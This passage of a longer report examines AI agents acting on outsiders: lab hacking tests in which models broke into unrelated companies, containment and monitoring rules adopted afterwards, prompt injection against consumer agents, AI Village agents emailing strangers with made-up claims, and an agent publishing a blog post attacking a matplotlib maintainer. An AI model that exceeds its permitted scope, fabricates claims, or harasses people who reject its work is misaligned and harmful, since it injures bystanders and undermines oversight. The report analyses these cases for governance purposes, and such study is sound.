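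The laboratories disagreed about whether to tell the public. Google thought its incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticized Google for keeping them quiet for months. That criticism is slightly unfair, since Irregular says it told the laboratories only in late July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed the incidents.

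Still, Google's case shows why public disclosure is useful. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own incident, which led Anthropic to alert Irregular. Google then learned in late July of break-ins that had happened in May. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, the other owners might have found out much later.

None of Anthropic's reports from July to September mentions compensation. In the July report, Anthropic said it was working with the affected organisations to repair the damage, which could be worth more to them than a payment. But investigating a break-in takes staff time even if the intruder meant no harm, and these organisations had no part in the tests. The laboratory that ordered the test should pay for that time without waiting to be asked.

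### New rules for testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them after asking its testing partners to commit to new practices:

1. The test environment has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before each test.
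2. Under close human supervision, the model first tries to escape from the environment, so that the partner can repair any weakness.
3. The partner confirms that the exercise has a solution.
4. The prompt states which targets and actions the model may use.
5. A monitor that knows these limits watches the run, ends it if the model breaks them, and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may lead the model to treat whatever it finds as simulated. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding its own live monitoring.

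These are good rules, but they leave the checking to the testers. Sabin quotes a source who said the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Requiring an independent person to approve the environment before the first run would have forced them to agree.

Outside reviews have so far taken place after the incidents. METR spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic then signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. METR could read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it.

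This is much better access than METR had for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Greater access can bring more secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors, though METR could disclose the removal. A report on a break-in should need fewer cuts, because details of what happened to somebody else's computer are rarely trade secrets.

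### Critics and a call for federal rules

Some critics suspected the companies of advertising. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta paraphrased Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The law firm Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. Companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models, but this theory does not explain why Google said nothing in public for weeks, or why a government body reported similar behaviour.

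Others thought the laboratories were making too much of the models' behaviour. Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that OpenAI's incident was mainly a containment failure, that Anthropic's offered the same lessons, and that ordinary security practice still decides the outcome. A closed connection would have prevented all of the Irregular incidents, so the argument fits them well. It fits the British incident less well because AISI had opened the connection itself and the agents never broke out of their environment.

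The cryptographer Matthew Green doubted that sandboxes would be enough. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he warned that personal AI agents exchanging emails and shared documents would provide "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs."

In an August letter about the Meta incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose. The letter described misconfigurations as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The anti-hacking law under which a jury convicted Morris is a poor fit for these incidents, because nobody at the laboratories or Irregular seems to have meant to enter an outsider's computer.

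## AI agents deployed on other people's platforms

Unlike the laboratories that ran the hacking tests, the user of a consumer agent wants it to use outsiders' computers. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that can order groceries online or call customer service for its user. Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) reports that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada. These users chose to have an agent, but the shops and customer service staff may never have been asked whether they agree to deal with it.

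### What a user can agree to

OpenAI launched consumer agents called dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. A dot keeps working between conversations, and its web browser runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

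Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, explains most of the permissions this would involve:

1. The user connects her email account and chooses what the dot may do on its own.
2. The dot reads her email in the background and finds the receipt. According to Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, it does this background reading with tools that cannot change anything.
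3. The dot asks before it opens the shop's website, provided she has kept the setting that makes it ask about each new site.
4. It asks to sign in. She checks the web address and approves a saved login. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says, the AI model does not see the password.
5. She approves the refund request, and the dot sends it.

The user's approval of the login lasts until the shop's session expires, so the dot can return without asking her again. OpenAI says it designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking, and that users must carry out the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

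These are good controls, but they all protect the user. The other people in the example have agreed to much less:

| Who | What they agreed to | What nobody asked them |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The email connection, the website, the login and the refund request | Whether she approves of each step in between |
| The shop | Her account, under the shop's own terms | Whether an AI agent may use it |
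| The employee who handles the refund | Dealing with customers | Whether to deal with customers' software |
| People who have emailed the user | Writing to her | Whether an agent may read what they wrote |

A shop may welcome the business that an AI agent brings. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in November, it had already connected Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*). Those companies presumably agreed to the agent's visits. A shop without such an arrangement with OpenAI cannot easily find out whether the company's dots will visit it, because OpenAI has not published a list of the websites where they can sign in.

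The people who have emailed the user are in a weaker position. OpenAI says users cannot currently view or delete individual memories that a dot has formed. If someone regretted emailing a friend about an illness and asked the friend to delete the email, the friend could do so without knowing whether the dot still had the information. This differs from letting a secretary read the post, as busy people have always done, because a secretary can be asked to keep quiet.

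Strangers can also influence what a dot does by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. These instructions may trick the agent into doing something its user never requested, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI says its defences reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. So a shop that receives a strange request from a customer's account can't be sure the customer wanted it.

The user can pause her dot at any time, which OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* presents as a basic control. She can also sign it out of a website by clearing its cookies. The shop can suspend her account or try to block the agent's traffic. A friend or a refund clerk has none of these controls and would have to ask her to stop the agent.

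Muse divides permission in a similar way. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that connecting a retailer, letting the agent read an inbox and authorising a purchase are three separate permissions, and that the user must approve every purchase. This sensibly protects the user's money, but an agent can impose on other people without buying anything.

### The AI Village emails

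AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a small non-profit. Since April 2025 it has given several AI agents a computer each, a group chat and open-ended goals, starting with raising money for charity. Each agent also has a Google account with an email address. Visitors could originally talk to the agents and help them when they got stuck. According to the AI Village blog, the organisers closed the chat to visitors as the models improved, to observe what the agents did on their own.

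For Christmas Day 2025, one project gave its AI agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness." One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, chose to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the episode from the project's public records. The agent found Pike's email address in the records of a change to Go's code. About six minutes later, it had written and sent him a six-paragraph letter of appreciation, which nobody read before it went out. It then checked that the number of messages in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

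Pike was furious and said so publicly, in very strong language. The letter disclosed that it came from an AI system and warned that conversations with the system were published online by default, so a complaint sent in reply might appear on the project's website.

Other programmers received emails too. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails", although that day's goal had not mentioned emails. Python creator Guido van Rossum and programmer Dan Abramov complained. The agents then began designing a system for people to opt in to acts of kindness.

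The organisers already had a warning from November, when they reported that four agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which kept many emails from reaching anyone. They sent about 21 emails a day, few enough for one person to read before they went out, as the Zurich researchers did with their bots' Reddit comments.

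Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really considered what to do about it. He said the agents needed email for the real-world tasks the team wanted to study, such as running a shop or organising an event. He conceded that the team should probably have acted when the agents started writing to charities. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that he still defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

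Binksmith thought the emails wasted very little of anyone's time. He was probably right about this one experiment, since a person can delete a thank-you note in seconds. His argument is weaker when many people run agents. If each of Muse's 11 million North American users had an agent that wrote to one stranger a week, the agents would send about 1.6 million messages a day. Willison objected that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

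The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and Binksmith reported that they were complying. Willison first thought disabling their email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere, so it needed the instruction as well. The team could have combined the instruction with controls outside the agents, by holding each message to a new recipient until a person approved it and blocking websites that offer free email. It could also have recruited a few hundred people who were happy to hear from AI agents, much as the agents proposed after the complaints.

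### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library that scientists use to draw charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, like the one that Wikipedia's editors blocked a month later. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, rejected the change because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. Such easy tasks help newcomers learn how the project works, and when an agent completes one in minutes, newcomers lose a chance to practise.

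The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* reports that the post named him and called him a prejudiced gatekeeper. Shambaugh says the agent went through his past work on the project to argue that he was a hypocrite, and speculated about his motives. The agent later published an apology.

Shambaugh worried less about the insult than about how an AI system screening job applications might treat it. A person who searched for his name could look up the original discussion and see that the complaint was silly, but Shambaugh was not confident that such a system would do the same.

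Shambaugh did not know whose agent it was and publicly asked the operator to contact him. The operator eventually posted an anonymous explanation, describing the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The agent's instructions were to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and submit the results. A separate file defined its personality and contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right.

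The operator supervised the agent mainly through short messages and often left it to decide how to answer people. The operator denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally.

Nobody can check all this because the operator stayed anonymous, but even if entirely true, it is a poor defence. Someone who tells an agent not to back down, then lets it argue with strangers unsupervised, should expect some unpleasant arguments. The agent also told the operator about the trouble, and the operator could have taken the post down.

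Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse the agent's code but had no control over its blog. GitHub, which hosted both, could have suspended the account. GitHub's terms, like Wikipedia's rules, allow automated accounts only if a person takes responsibility for them, but Shambaugh had no one to contact. Only the operator could turn off the agent, and the operator let it run for several more days.

### Amazon against Perplexity

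Unlike Pike and Shambaugh, Amazon went to court. Its dispute with Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser became public in November 2025, according to Campbell (2026) in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The two companies disagree about whether a customer's permission is enough for the assistant to use a site when the site's owner objects.

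Amazon argues that a customer can decide who sees her orders, but that Amazon owns the computers and sets the conditions for using them. It also complained that Perplexity's Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, which made the assistant hard to distinguish from a person, and that the assistant put customers' accounts at risk. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless".

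Perplexity argues that an assistant acting on a customer's instructions, with her login, should have the same rights as she does. For example, if she may compare two kettles and buy one, she may use software to do it for her. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, since sponsored products don't lead an AI assistant to buy on impulse.

Comparing Amazon to an ordinary shop can support both sides. If a customer sent a friend to buy a kettle, the shop would normally serve him. But the shop could also ask the friend to leave, and the customer's permission would not entitle him to stay. If the AI assistant is more like a pair of glasses than a friend, however, Amazon is acting like a shop that tries to control what its customers wear.

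The appeals judges sided with Perplexity in August 2026, treating the assistant as the customer's tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". They ruled only on whether to keep a temporary ban during the lawsuit. Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) notes that the lawsuit continues.

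Amazon lost its injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent, but it may still have other claims, such as breach of its terms of use. The ruling also does not oblige a website to serve an agent it can recognise. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that websites now face agents that no statute lets them bar.

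In September, Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent Muse after Meta refused its request to remove Amazon's site from the agent. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) reports that customers who try to use Muse on the site receive an automatic message calling it unauthorised. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

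The Perplexity ruling may not help Meta or OpenAI much if Amazon sues them. The judges' reasoning depended on the Comet browser running on the customer's own computer, whereas a dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), Muse gives each user a virtual machine, which presumably runs on Meta's computers. A court might decide that these companies contact Amazon themselves, as Power Ventures contacted Facebook. A customer's permission would then be enough for an agent running on her own computer but not for one running on the company's, even if both made the same purchase.

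### Identifying an agent

A website can set conditions for agents only if it can recognise them. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues, who study the governance of AI, proposed that AI systems carry identifiers, so that anyone who deals with one can find out what it is and who answers for it. Internet engineers have since worked on a technical standard called Web Bot Auth, which works roughly as follows:

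1. The company that runs an agent publishes a cryptographic key.
2. The agent attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website.
3. The website checks the signature against the published key, and then admits the agent, limits it or turns it away.

In 2025, OpenAI began signing the requests sent by ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, checks such signatures for its customers. Visa has built a version of this system for payments.

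This kind of signature identifies the company, not the user, which largely answers the privacy objection. If every agent carried its user's name, a pharmacy and a newspaper could combine their records and learn what the user had bought and read. The company would only need to know who the user is and pass on complaints, much as PlanetLab's staff did for researchers.

The objection about competition is harder to answer. Once agents identify themselves, a large shop can turn away its rivals' agents and admit only its own. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, including Buy for Me, which orders goods from other retailers' websites. In January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for Buy for Me without asking them, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. Amazon's demand that agents respect a site's wishes would be more convincing if it had asked those retailers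 first. One possible compromise is to let a site set conditions on speed, security and identification, as long as it applies them to its own agents too.

Enforcement is also a problem. A signature can prove that a request came from OpenAI, but an unsigned request could come from a human visitor or from an agent like OpenClaw, which anyone can run at home through an ordinary browser. A web signature would not have helped Pike or Shambaugh, since the agents in both cases admitted to being AI.

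### Site permissions and registers of operators

Website owners can already publish a text file called robots.txt that lists the pages particular programs should avoid. Programs can read the file and ignore it, and the standard for these files, published in 2022, states that they are not a form of access authorisation.

Search engines mostly respect robots.txt when they collect pages on their own initiative. But OpenAI, Google and Perplexity say in their documentation that robots.txt may not apply, or generally doesn't, when they fetch a page because a user asked for it. This is arguably reasonable, since a person's browser doesn't check the file either. As a result, though, the most widely adopted form of machine-readable permission has little effect on consumer agents.

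Robots.txt is too crude for AI agents. A theatre might want agents to look up performance times but not to buy tickets, or to buy at most four. Robots.txt can mark the booking page as off limits to a program but cannot express a limit of four. A more detailed standard could, but small sites would need simple defaults, since their owners are unlikely to write rules for every kind of agent. Individuals have even less protection, because there is no standard way to mark an email address as closed to AI agents.

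A register of operators would help when something goes wrong. Wikipedia's bot approvals serve as one for a single site, but the web as a whole has no equivalent. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It mainly lists products, and someone who deploys an agent on open-source projects would not normally appear in it.

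Hosts could keep the contact details of each agent's operator confidential and forward complaints, as domain registrars often do for website owners. Shambaugh could then have reached the operator on the first day. An operator could still give false details, but the host would have a simple reason to suspend the account when a complaint went unanswered. A public register of everyone who runs an agent would be excessive, because it would expose hobbyists to harassment and the paperwork would be far harder for a student than for a large company.

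### Limits on copies, and reporting incidents

Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Some products have limits that partly serve this purpose. For instance, OpenAI lets each member of an organisation's workspace create one personal dot. OpenAI can easily enforce this limit because it runs the dots itself.

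However, the limit does not restrict how many websites or people one dot can contact, and the AI Village emails came from only a handful of agents. A limit on messages to strangers would have prevented more of the trouble. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, only the sites and email providers that the agent uses can impose either kind of limit.

Governments have gone furthest with incident reporting. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Both laws target severe harm and put the duty on the model's developer. An unwanted letter or a nasty blog post would not qualify, and neither Sage nor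 the person behind MJ Rathbun had developed the model they used.

Extending these laws to every annoying email would give officials too many trivial reports to handle. It would be better to start with the companies that host agents or provide their accounts. They could collect complaints and publish how many they receive and how they respond. Pike and Shambaugh could draw attention to their cases because many programmers already knew their names or their work, but a charity worker who received one of AI Village's error-filled emails in November would have needed somewhere to report it.
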